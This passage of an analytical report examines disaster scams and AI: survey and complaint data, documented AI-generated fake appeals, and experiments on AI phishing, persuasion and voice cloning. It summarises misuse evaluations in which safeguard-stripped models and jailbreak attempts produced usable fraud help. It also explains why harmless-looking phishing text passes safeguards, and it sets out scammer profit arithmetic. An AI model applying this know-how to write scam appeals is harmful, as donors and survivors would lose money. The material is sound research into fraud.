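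The phrase "seemed like a scam" leads to both overcounting and undercounting. A wary survivor may suspect a pushy but honest roofer, or a genuine call from FEMA. A survivor who believes a false offer won't report it unless they find out later. Undercounting matters more as synthetic media improve. GAO's list of warning signs for fake charity websites still includes poor spelling and grammar, which AI can easily fix. If scams become more convincing, the share of survivors who notice suspicious offers could fall while losses rise.

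The survey also has no comparison group, since the bureau did not ask other people about scam offers. The Office for National Statistics reported in *Phishing attacks* (2022), using the Crime Survey for England and Wales, that about half of adults had received a message in the previous month that may have been phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to get money or data. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but some of the offers that displaced Americans remembered would probably have reached them anyway, so the bureau's survey can't measure a surge in scam offers after a disaster.

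### The accountants' poll

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) commissioned an online poll of 2,093 adults from The Harris Poll in June 2025. AICPA's *More than One-Third of Americans Have Experienced Fraudulent Activities* (2025) reports that 37% of Americans have experienced fraud after a natural disaster affected them "personally and/or professionally". Identity theft was the most common kind, at 14%, and contractor fraud the least common, at 8%.

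The 37% covers a lifetime, not a year, and uses a broad definition of fraud. GAO notes that it includes price gouging, which is often illegal after a disaster but need not involve deception. The share of people affected by disasters also looks high. According to GAO, 53% of the Harris sample said a natural disaster had affected them at some time, whereas 30% in Verasight's poll said a major one had. If Verasight's figure is right for serious disasters, the 37% must include many people who were only slightly affected by one.

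GAO's main objection is to the sampling. Harris surveyed people who had chosen to take part in online polls, so nobody knows how likely each adult was to be included. Harris adjusts for this and gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points, but GAO says outsiders can't properly assess the quality of such estimates. It also warns against using the poll to compare types of fraud, which rules out conclusions such as "identity theft is nearly twice as common as contractor fraud". The pandemic survey that found implausibly many buyers of COVID-19 products also used an online panel.

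GAO accepted both the Census survey and the Harris poll only as "testimonial evidence" of how common these scams might be. That seems about right for the Harris poll but slightly harsh for the Census survey, which at least started from a random sample.

### Complaints to the National Center for Disaster Fraud

GAO reviewed complaints from 2023 and 2024 that the National Center for Disaster Fraud had referred to other agencies, because these were likely to contain enough detail for an investigation. It excluded complaints related to COVID-19.

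| Type of possible scam | Referred complaints, 2023 and 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Identity theft | 2,167 |
| Home repair or contractor | 120 |
| Insurance | 90 |
| Government impersonation | 68 |
| Charity | 63 |

Staff could put one complaint under several headings, so the sum of 2,508 may include some complaints more than once. Staff also had no precise definitions to follow, and they could file a complaint under a general heading such as "other fraud" or "cybercrime", where GAO's search would have missed it.

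Identity theft makes up 86% of the total, but much of it may not involve scams on survivors. GAO notes that a thief might trick a survivor into giving their details over the phone or get the details from a company's data breach. In the second case the survivor has no contact with the thief, and if the thief uses the details to claim relief money, the crime is benefit fraud. Survivors also have a strong reason to report identity theft, since it can block their own aid.

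The other four types add up to only 341 complaints nationwide in two years. The Sarasota County contractor signed more than 38 contracts in early 2023. If all of those customers had complained to the centre, they would have made up nearly a third of the national total for contractor scams. Presumably most victims of such scams went to the police or a state agency, or told no one.

Other agencies hold more complaints but can't easily identify the ones about disasters. The FTC's shared database, Consumer Sentinel, has 46 contributors, including the FBI. In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, but that the government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur.

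### Why the gap is not a reporting rate

The number of displaced people who receive a possible scam offer and the number of referred complaints measure different things, so their ratio does not show how many disaster scams go unreported. If about 2.3 million displaced people a year receive such an offer, that makes 4.6 million in two years, or one referred complaint for every 1,800 people. This does not mean that 99.9% of disaster scams go unreported.

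The main difference is that the survey counts people who received offers, while most of the complaints presumably come from people who think they lost something. Someone who deletes a suspicious text or turns away a roofer has little to report. The complaints also cover only cases that the centre referred, and people could complain in many other places.

Each source also includes people the other leaves out. The complaints can come from donors, survivors who stayed at home and people whose data a thief bought online, none of whom answered the survey's question. People who responded in mid-2024 were describing the previous year, so they could not mention Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck in September and October 2024, while the complaint figures for 2024 do cover those months.

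Calculating a reporting rate for disaster scams would require knowing how many people lost money or data to one and how many of those people told an authority. GAO has sound reasons for thinking that these scams are underreported, but they don't establish the rate. GAO's reasons include shame, pessimism, not knowing how to report, and not having the time. A family living in a motel while it argues with an insurer has little time to file a report.

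### From offer to loss to report

National fraud surveys allow a rough estimate, but they cover the general public and ordinary scams, so using them requires assuming that disaster survivors behave like everyone else.

The best figure for the first step, from offer to response, comes from *Phishing attacks*. Of the adults in England and Wales who had received a phishing message, 3% said they had replied or clicked on a link. The share of those people who then lost money is unknown, so the estimate below assumes 10% to 50%.

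Keith Anderson, an economist at the FTC, found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) that 4.8% of American victims had complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. In *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021), Rachel Morgan of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, found that 14% of victims had told the police. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, fewer than one in seven frauds had been reported to the police or Action Fraud.

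The American rates probably differ because the surveys define fraud differently. Morgan counted 1.25% of adults as victims in a year, while the FTC's survey for 2017 counted 15.9%. The FTC's list includes weight-loss products that don't work, and few people report a $30 loss to the government.

| Step | Rate | People a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced adults who receive a scam-like offer | About 69% | 2.3 million |
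| Reply or click | 3% | 69,000 |
| Lose money | 10% to 50% (assumed) | 7,000 to 35,000 |
| Report it to any authority | 4.8% to 14% | 330 to 4,800 |

The centre referred about 170 complaints a year of the four types other than identity theft. That is about half of the lowest estimate and 4% of the highest, which is plausible for one hotline among many. Ordinary rates of ignoring offers and not reporting losses are therefore enough to explain the gap between the survey and the complaints, without assuming that disaster survivors report less often than other people.

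The 3% is probably the weakest figure. It describes messages, and a contractor in a survivor's home is surely harder to refuse than a text. Many survivors also get several offers in the month. Both points suggest that the true number of victims is higher. Reporting may also vary with age. Bagdoyan cites a Justice Department study that found people over and under 60 experience fraud at the same rate, and adds that older people tend to lose more and report less.

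The victims in Morgan's study lost an average of $1,090 each. At that average, 7,000 to 35,000 victims would lose $8 million to $38 million a year. Contractor scams cost more per victim (the Sarasota deposits ranged from $1,500 to $15,000), so the real total could be several times higher. That would still be much less than the $1 billion that GAO estimated FEMA had paid improperly after Katrina and Rita.

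These estimates do not show that survivors lose money more often than other people. At the ordinary rate of fraud, the 3.45 million displaced adults (the middle of GAO's range) would include about 3,600 victims in an average month by Morgan's definition and about 46,000 by the FTC's. The estimate of 7,000 to 35,000 victims in the month after a disaster falls between those two figures.

A survey would have to ask displaced people and everyone else the same questions about scam offers and losses to show whether disasters add to total fraud. The Census Bureau relaunched its Household Pulse Survey in January 2025 as the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), and Tipaldo and colleagues urged it to keep collecting data on disasters. Neither the bureau's *June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse* nor its *March 2026 HTOPS Household Pulse* lists any tables on natural disasters.

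## AI-generated appeals after disasters, 2023 to 2026

AI-generated disaster appeals are aimed mainly at donors, whom the Census survey left out. News stories about these appeals often fail to distinguish between misleading pictures, requests for money, and actual losses. In the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, false pictures misled a great many people and several appeals asked for money. The only published losses total at most $400, and nobody has reported that the page that collected the money used AI.

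### The Türkiye–Syria earthquake, 2023

The earthquake in Turkey and Syria on 6 February 2023 killed tens of thousands of people and set off appeals around the world. The BBC's *Scammers profit from Turkey-Syria earthquake*, published about a week later, describes suspicious appeals on Twitter, TikTok and PayPal. Only the Twitter appeal involved an AI-generated image.

The Twitter account posted the same appeal eight times in 12 hours. The appeal showed a firefighter holding a small child among collapsed buildings and gave the addresses of two cryptocurrency wallets. Panagiotis Kotridis, a senior Greek fire officer, had made the picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the account had taken it. Other users soon noticed that the firefighter had six fingers on his right hand. One of the wallet addresses had appeared in scam tweets in 2018, and the other had appeared beside pornography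 on a Russian social network. The account holder denied running a scam and offered receipts as proof, but had not sent any when the BBC published. The BBC did not report how much the wallets received.

TikTok viewers can send live streamers digital gifts that convert to money. The BBC reported on streams that asked for earthquake donations while showing old photographs, looped footage and recordings of television news. One ran for more than three hours with a blurred aerial picture and explosion sounds, while a man off camera laughed and spoke Chinese. Another used a photograph of a frightened child that had been on Twitter since 2018. The BBC does not mention AI in any of the streams or say how much they raised.

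After the Turkey-Syria earthquake, a Twitter account called @TurkeyRelief, which had 31 followers, collected $900 through a PayPal page before PayPal suspended its account. The page's creator gave $500 of this, apparently to make the page look active, so other people gave at most $400. The page was one of more than 100 earthquake fundraisers that appeared on PayPal within days. Some were fake, and many had raised less than £100. Ariano's *Beware of social media accounts asking for donations for Turkey-Syria earthquake victims*, written for the British consumer group Which?, describes similar accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Twitter.

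These sums are small compared with those from the Katrina charity scams, two of which raised at least $40,000 each. The FBI had already warned of false appeals by e-mail and on social networks in *Fraudsters Capitalize on Natural Disasters*, issued after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. In 2023 the AI-generated image of a firefighter served the same purpose as a stolen photograph on TikTok.

### Hurricane Helene, 2024

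The best-known AI image of Hurricane Helene shows a crying girl in a boat on a flooded street, holding a puppy. *AI 'deepfakes' of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media*, a story from the American radio company Audacy, says that thousands of well-meaning people shared fake pictures of the storm's aftermath. In a second version of the image, the girl wears a different life jacket and the puppy is a different colour.

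Audacy's story opens with a warning to donors, but the posts it describes made political claims that Ukraine or "illegal aliens" were getting more money than the hurricane's victims. Audacy reports no losses and no posts that used the image to ask for donations. The image is good evidence that synthetic images of a disaster can spread widely, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

Audacy repeats advice to zoom in on hands and to run a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Both methods worked in 2023, when extra fingers gave away the firefighter image and a search traced the picture of the frightened child to 2018. They work less well now because image generators rarely get hands wrong and a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to find. AI has clearly weakened a guardian here, although that guardian is only a sceptical member of the public using a search engine.

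### Warnings and old footage, 2025

On 16 January 2025, while the Los Angeles fires were still burning, the FBI issued *Beware of Charitable Fraud Related to Mass Casualty and Disaster Events* (2025), which warns donors that scammers may pose as relief agencies or well-known victims, and that AI may make them look more genuine. The warning gives no example from the fires.

tabiji's *Charity & Disaster Scams* (2026), an online scam guide, gives a more specific account. It says a website for survivors of the Eaton fire, one of the Los Angeles fires, was registered three days after the fires began, and that its operators later faced federal fraud charges. But it names no defendant, court or date, so readers can't check the account. The guide also repeats an unsupported loss figure, which is another reason not to rely on it.

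After an earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025, a video of a collapsing tower block drew more than 5 million views in under 24 hours. DW (2025), the German broadcaster, found that the footage was real but showed the 2023 earthquake. Many of the more than 3,000 people who commented believed it was new. DW's fact check concerns only the false claim, not a request for money. Probably few AI images of a disaster have spread much faster, and the person who posted the video only had to change the caption.

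Officials issued similar warnings later in the year. After the Texas floods of 4 July, the FBI (2025) told people in the Texas Hill Country to watch for fake charities and quoted its national complaint total for 2024, the year before the floods. When Hurricane Melissa struck the Caribbean in October, *Attorney General Raoul Cautions Donors to Be Wary of Scams* (2025) urged Illinois residents to research a charity before giving. Such warnings are sensible, but agencies publish them after almost every large disaster, so they do not show that a scam has happened.

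### Cloned state websites

The clearest case of an AI image in a disaster appeal aimed at American donors is the picture of the US vice president on some of the cloned state emergency websites described earlier. The attorney general's staff who had the sites taken down told GAO that they did not know of anyone who had donated. Some people may still have donated, because a donor who thought the site was genuine would have had no reason to complain. GAO does not name the state or the disaster.

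The copying probably mattered more here than AI did. Anyone can duplicate a public web page with ordinary software, and the copy keeps the government's wording and design, so checking for bad spelling would not expose it. The vice president's picture added some authority, but the page would have looked like the state's without it.

### The disasters of 2026

There is less evidence for 2026. An undated FTC alert names flooding in Nepal and Tibet and earthquakes in Venezuela, Japan and Colombia as disasters that people might want to give to. It warns that scammers invent charities or impersonate famous ones, and advises against giving to anyone who accepts only cash, gift cards, wire transfers or cryptocurrency. It does not describe a particular scam, report losses or mention AI, so it doesn't show whether AI-generated appeals followed these disasters. They may well have, and reports in Spanish,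 Japanese or Nepali would be the best place to look for them.

| Case | Did it mislead people? | Did it ask for money? | Money known to have been taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI firefighter on Twitter, 2023 | Yes, though users spotted the fake | Yes, in cryptocurrency | None reported |
| TikTok earthquake streams, 2023 (no AI reported) | Yes, with old pictures and looped footage | Yes, as digital gifts | No figure |
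| @TurkeyRelief on PayPal, 2023 (no AI reported) | Posed as a relief effort | Yes | $400 at most |
| AI girl with puppy, 2024 | Yes, widely | Not in the posts reported | None reported |
| Old Istanbul footage, 2025 (no AI) | Yes, with over 5 million views | Not reported | None reported |
| Cloned state websites with AI image | Unknown | Yes, through a donation link | None known |

The table leaves out the Los Angeles fires, Hurricane Melissa and the 2026 disasters, for which the official sources contain only warnings.

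The cases also lean towards pictures, because a picture can show visible signs that AI made it. AI-written text is much harder to detect. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested 14 detector set-ups, without extra training, on their ability to tell AI-written disaster posts from human ones. They built 12,000 short texts from real posts about nine disasters. Each original had a proofread copy, an AI post that stated the same facts, and a more emotional version of the AI post. The detectors scored between 0.402 and 0.517 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. When set to raise few false alarms, the best detector caught only 3.6% of the AI posts.

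Training a detector on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, but much of the gain came from surface features that a scammer could easily change, such as hashtags, punctuation and length. A simple classifier that used only seven such features scored 0.784 when separating the original posts from the factual AI ones. The posts were not donation appeals, so the result applies to appeals only roughly, but it suggests that nobody can say how many of the fake appeals since 2023 had AI-written text, and the number could be large.

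### Charity fraud in the FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. According to the warning from January 2025, IC3 received more than 4,500 complaints in 2024 about fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, with losses of about $96 million. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 662 complaints of charity fraud for 2025, with losses of $7,907,609.

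| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | More than 4,500 | 662 |
| Reported losses | About $96 million | $7.9 million |
| What the figure covers | Charities, crowdfunding and disaster campaigns | "Charity" as a crime type |
| Average loss per complaint | About $21,000 | About $12,000 |

These figures do not show that charity fraud fell by 92%. Total losses reported to IC3 rose by 26% in the same year. According to its annual report, IC3 did not capture charity as a crime type in 2023 or 2024, so the 2024 figure must come from some other count, perhaps a search of the complaints' text. The FBI does not explain this count in the warning. The 2024 figure is also broader, since it includes crowdfunding.

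So the figures cannot show whether disaster years stand out. Hurricanes Helene and Milton make 2024 an obvious candidate, but there is no 2023 figure to compare it with, and 2025 had the Los Angeles fires, the Texas floods and Hurricane Melissa. There is no longer-running series either. The FBI had a charity category in 2017, the year of Harvey and Irma, when one state's table listed losses of $7,049, but the category was gone by 2023. Even an unbroken series would mix disaster appeals with fake cancer charities and other donation scams.

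In the 2025 figures, charity was the smallest crime type by both complaints and losses, with about one complaint in 1,500. People under 60 who gave their age filed 484 of the charity complaints and lost an average of about $3,700. The other 178 complaints came from people who were 60 or over or gave no age. They lost an average of about $34,000, which made up 77% of all charity losses. Losses that large are unlikely to be impulse donations to a stranger's hurricane appeal. The complaints seem to come mostly from people with large losses, so someone who sent $50 to a fake relief page is probably missing from the figures. Some victims may also be counted under other crime types, since a person who gave through a cloned state website could reasonably report it as government impersonation.

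### Numbers with no source

Several striking statistics about disaster charity scams circulate online. A search for their origins found no primary source for any of them.

The most specific claim is that fake charities stole $34 million in recent disasters. *Charity Scams* (2026), a page on the unofficial site AttorneyGeneral.net, splits the total into $18 million for Helene, $12 million for Milton and $4 million for the California wildfires. It cites no sources and dates both hurricanes to 2025, although they struck in 2024. The tabiji guide gives the same total, split and wrong year, and credits unnamed "industry reporting". The two pages are not independent confirmation, because one may have copied the other or both may have copied a third.

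The $30 million figure for Helene and Milton is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's data. AttorneyGeneral.net puts the average loss to a fake crowdfunding page at $150, which would mean 200,000 deceived donors. If they reported at the ordinary rates for fraud, 4.8% to 14%, they would have made roughly 10,000 to 28,000 complaints. The FBI received about 4,500 in 2024 for charity, crowdfunding and disaster campaigns combined. People also complain to the police, the FTC and their state, so this does not disprove the figure, but it is a reason to find out who produced it before using it.

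AttorneyGeneral.net also says that charity scams "surge 400%" after major disasters, without specifying what rises, from what level, or over how many weeks. The number cannot come from an IC3 charity series for Helene and Milton, because IC3 did not keep one that year. It could not have come from the National Center for Disaster Fraud either, which recorded complaints about disasters and had no figures from ordinary months for comparison.

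isthisascam.to's *Disaster Scams* says the centre estimates that 5% to 10% of donations after disasters go to fraudulent operations. But the centre's officials told GAO they had concerns about using its database to estimate even the number of scams. A complaint database also has no record of what people gave to honest charities, so it can't show what share of donations goes to fraud.

In September 2025 the Oklahoma television station KJRH reported that deepfake scams had caused more than $200 million in losses in the first three months of the year, attributing the figure to the FBI. The story, *Consumers losing millions to phony natural disaster scams created with AI* (2025), then turns to fake disaster appeals, but the figure does not measure disaster fraud. The amount is believable for AI-related crime as a whole, for which the FBI later reported $893 million in losses in 2025. Losses from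 all charity fraud reported to IC3 that year, with or without AI, were $7.9 million.

### Speed, languages and small disasters

Brian Long of the security company Adaptive Security told KJRH that scammers, mostly overseas, can make disaster deepfakes in minutes with cheap tools. He is surely right, but the cases give little sign that the speed matters. Scammers were already quick after Katrina, and in Istanbul old footage was available immediately. @TurkeyRelief had joined Twitter in January 2023, before the earthquake, so its owner may have renamed an existing account. It had only 31 followers, and making a picture faster would not have given it a larger audience. AI might save more time after a sudden disaster in a remote place, where there are few real pictures in the first hours, but none of the documented cases fits that description.

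Language was also not much of a barrier to fraud in 2023. A man speaking Chinese ran a stream with an English caption for a disaster in Türkiye, and the person behind the firefighter appeal used Google Translate to answer the BBC's questions. Newer models can write naturally and keep up a conversation, which should help scammers most with donors who have personal ties to a place. Illinois's attorney general said of Melissa that residents with family roots in the Caribbean might be moved to give. An appeal in Nepali to Nepalis working abroad would once have needed a Nepali speaker. Nobody has documented an AI-written appeal of that sort after the 2026 floods, but English-language agencies and reporters would be unlikely to notice one.

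Cheap AI content might also make it worthwhile to run fake appeals for disasters that were previously too small to attract them. If many PayPal fundraisers raised under £100 after one of the deadliest earthquakes of the century, appeals for a flood that gets a hundredth of the attention might bring in about £1 each. AI can produce the words and pictures for less than that, but the scammer still needs an audience and a way to collect the money, and PayPal closes fraudulent accounts that it finds.

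However, the BBC found that scammers reuse the same cryptocurrency addresses and websites from one news story to the next. Reusing a wallet that dates from 2018 for another flood costs nothing extra, and somebody running hundreds of appeals at once might be content with £1 from each. Fake appeals for local disasters are therefore plausible, but there is almost no evidence of them. The documented appeals all followed disasters that made world or national news, which is also where journalists and attorneys general look. The closest thing to a local test is a KJRH story that includes an interview with a man who lost his family home in a wildfire at Mannford, Oklahoma, and it reports no fake appeal in his town's name.

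## What AI changes for a scammer: experiments and complaint data

The fake appeals since 2023 show that scammers use AI, but not how much it helps them. Researchers have tried to measure that by sending people harmless phishing emails, asking them for small donations and playing them cloned voices. AI did better than humans in some of these tests and worse in others, and it usually cost far less. But almost all the tests stop before anyone loses money, so they don't measure how often a click or a promise leads to a payment.

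### Personalised emails

In the largest test, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*) sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Some people got a generic message written by a person or by a language model. Others got a message that software had tailored to them from public web pages, without human help. For another 100 people, the researchers wrote tailored messages by hand. They then counted who clicked the link.

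| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper's figure of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails is a share of emails sent, not delivered.) The hand-written emails did best, but there were only 99 of them, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. They took nearly 12 hours to write, while the software produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics chip, at an estimated cost of less than three cents each.

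Personalisation probably increased clicks over generic emails by less than the headline figures. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, reports that it multiplied clicks by 2.4, and the paper reports 2.7. But the software could personalise emails only for people it had found online. Most of the generic emails seem to have gone to people with little or no public presence, who clicked less often whatever they received. Among the roughly 600 people with public information who got a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and how much information about them was online. The simple average of these rates is about 6%, which suggests that personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.7.

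A real attack with a stronger model might get more clicks, because the university warned staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used small models that ran on their own computers. But the university set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the click rates. That may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

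Earlier work found much higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people, mostly at universities, in four groups of about 25. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates. The participants had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, and many of the messages offered research work to people looking for it. A rate near 10% is a better guide to how often people click when they haven't volunteered.

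Only one of the experiments focused on older people, who lose the most in the FBI's charity complaints. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent them 268 AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on one. That is 4.5% of the emails, about the same as the German staff's response to generic messages. The study had no group that received human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made any difference, and members of a computer club may be warier than most people their age.

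Personal details make a scam email more convincing only if they are right. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated AI-written emails with one of four levels of detail about their jobs, from the name of the employer up to a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a worker said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew every email was fake, so the survey measures how believable the messages looked, not how people would respond to them in a real inbox.

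An email's topic may matter more than whether AI wrote it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test at another university. Of 227 people who received an AI-written email on a timely topic, 40 clicked. Of 216 who received one on a common phishing topic, one did. A disaster gives every scammer a timely topic, whether or not they use AI. The test is also one of the few to record what people did after clicking. Of the 87 people who clicked on any of the AI-written emails, 35 (about 40%) entered data. People are presumably less willing to send money than to type a password.

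### Raising donations

The experiment closest to a charity appeal is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 online participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, an AI model that was also trying to raise money, or, for comparison, an AI model discussing something unrelated. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

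On average, people who had talked to the fundraising AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The estimate of the 14.7 pence gap is more precise, with a margin of about 3.4 pence either way. Most of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more, and a smaller part from more people giving.

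Some of this should carry over to fraudulent appeals, because the donations were real money and a fake charity can use the same model. Having no true achievements to describe would not hinder the fake charity much. In the paper's other experiments, on political opinions, false claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, but a scammer needs each person to give only once.

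The three-to-one ratio should not carry over to fake disaster appeals. Participants were paid to sit through a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, whereas most people delete a stranger's appeal. Save the Children is a real and famous charity, and donors gave from a bonus they had just earned. They didn't have to hand over a card number, which is the point at which a wary donor to a fake appeal is most likely to stop. People who see an appeal after an earthquake may also already want to give, so persuasion would add less.

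AI's persuasive advantage may be smaller on a phone call than in text. In one of the opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at a human pace and length, and it no longer had an advantage over champion debaters. The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can deliver, and a phone call has no room for 300-word replies, though the study did not test speech.

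### Scams that take weeks

In romance-baiting scams, the scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then persuades them to "invest" in a fake scheme. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendship stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Volunteers texted for seven days with two partners, one human and one an AI agent, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more.

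The sample of 22 was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised criminals. The two partners also recommended different apps. Still, like the donation experiment, the result suggests that an always attentive AI can win a stranger's cooperation by text.

The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. About 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and befriended them, which AI does well. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that they or their colleagues used AI every day, mainly to translate and polish messages. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. The compounds also had their most senior people handle the last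 stage, taking the money.

None of the documented disaster appeals used this method. It would work better on survivors than on donors, because a patient scammer could pose as an adviser throughout a long rebuilding.

### Cloned voices

A scammer who calls a family and claims to be a relative stranded by a flood needs a convincing voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners on real and cloned voices of 220 speakers. The clones came from a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that voice. When the clips came from two different real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes about 11% of the time.

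The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mistaking about a third of real voices for fakes helps a scammer nearly as much as mistaking fakes for real voices, because it makes people's suspicion unreliable.

The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. They were also judging strangers' voices, and a mother may be better at judging her son's. But she would probably be frightened, on a poor line, and not expecting a fake. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in 2025, found that 50 listeners could tell generic AI voices from human ones fairly well, with a score equivalent to about 74% correct for someone with no bias either way. Generic voices are easier to spot because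 they don't copy anyone. Training people to listen more carefully doesn't look promising so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, from March 2026, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make listeners better at identifying those voices.

### How much chatbots teach a would-be fraudster

In all these experiments, capable researchers used the AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead studied how much a criminal could learn from it. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 tests on 14 language models. The tests covered romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses, and each followed the crime stage by stage, from planning to avoiding detection. Another model graded the answers from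 1 (a refusal) to 6, using standards the researchers had developed with police and policy experts.

Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for practical usefulness, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material without changing it. For two models whose safeguards had been removed, that share was 22.5%. The skill of the imagined criminal made little difference.

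This result need not contradict the phishing and donation studies, because they measured different things. Mai and colleagues asked for help with crimes, which a model can refuse. An email inviting someone to a research project, or an appeal for flood victims, looks harmless. Heiding and colleagues point out that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. So safeguards may do a fair amount to stop complete beginners from learning to scam, but little to stop experienced scammers from writing better messages. If that is right, AI does more to help existing scammers reach new targets than to create new scammers.

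The institute's result also has limits. The researchers tried only simple ways to get round the safeguards, tested models from 2025 and earlier, and looked only at text. They also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of running the searches.

### The FBI's count of AI-related complaints

The FBI's annual report on internet crime gives the only large count of cases. For 2025 it lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, out of a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. Their average loss was about $39,900, compared with about $20,300 for other complaints.

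The true share of scams that involve AI is probably higher, because the FBI can count only cases in which somebody noticed or suspected AI, and well-written text gives victims no sign of it. If scammers used AI in 20% of cases, and one in ten of those victims realised and reported it, the FBI would count 2%. A true share of 50% could produce much the same complaint data if fewer victims noticed.

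The count could also be too high for some kinds of scam, because people blame AI for what human scammers did. Suppose that 10% of scam callers use a cloned voice and that victims judge voices as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study. Victims would correctly identify 6% of all calls as AI and wrongly identify another 29% as AI, so more than four-fifths of the reported "AI voices" would be human. The error is surely smaller in practice, because real victims don't go through their calls asking whether each voice is AI.

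The $893 million also includes money that some victims would have lost to an ordinary scam, since a scam counts in full even if AI only corrected its grammar. The larger average loss might mean that AI helps scammers take more. It might equally mean that gangs already running scams that took large sums adopted AI sooner, or that people who lose a lot write longer, more detailed complaints.

The complaints provide very little information about disasters. If the 662 charity complaints in 2025 involved AI at the average rate, that would be about 15 cases nationwide. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the use of AI in scams is well documented, but systematic data on how common and harmful it is remain limited. Data on disaster scams are still limited in the same way.

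### When personalisation pays

A simple calculation shows when it is worth a scammer's while to personalise. For each person targeted,

profit = a × b × V × (1 − f) − c

Here a is the share of people who click, b the share of clickers who then pay, V the loss per victim, f the share of the takings lost to cashing out, and c the cost of the email. The first part of the formula corresponds to p × G in the earlier formula. The formula omits the risk of getting caught.

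The click rates come from the German experiment. AI personalisation costs three cents and sending any email costs about a cent, a figure from Heiding and colleagues. Hand-written emails took about seven minutes each, valued at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use for an offender abroad. They estimate the loss per victim at $136. They found no credible figure for b, so they borrowed one from legitimate online marketing, where the median share of visitors who buy is 2.35% and the lowest for any industry is 0.6%. No published source gives the cost of cash-out, so the table assumes that it takes half, to cover fees, helpers and frozen accounts.

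| Per 10,000 people | Generic email | Personalised by AI | Personalised by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 390 | 1,000 | 2,420 |
| Victims, at 2.35% of clicks | 9 | 24 | 57 |
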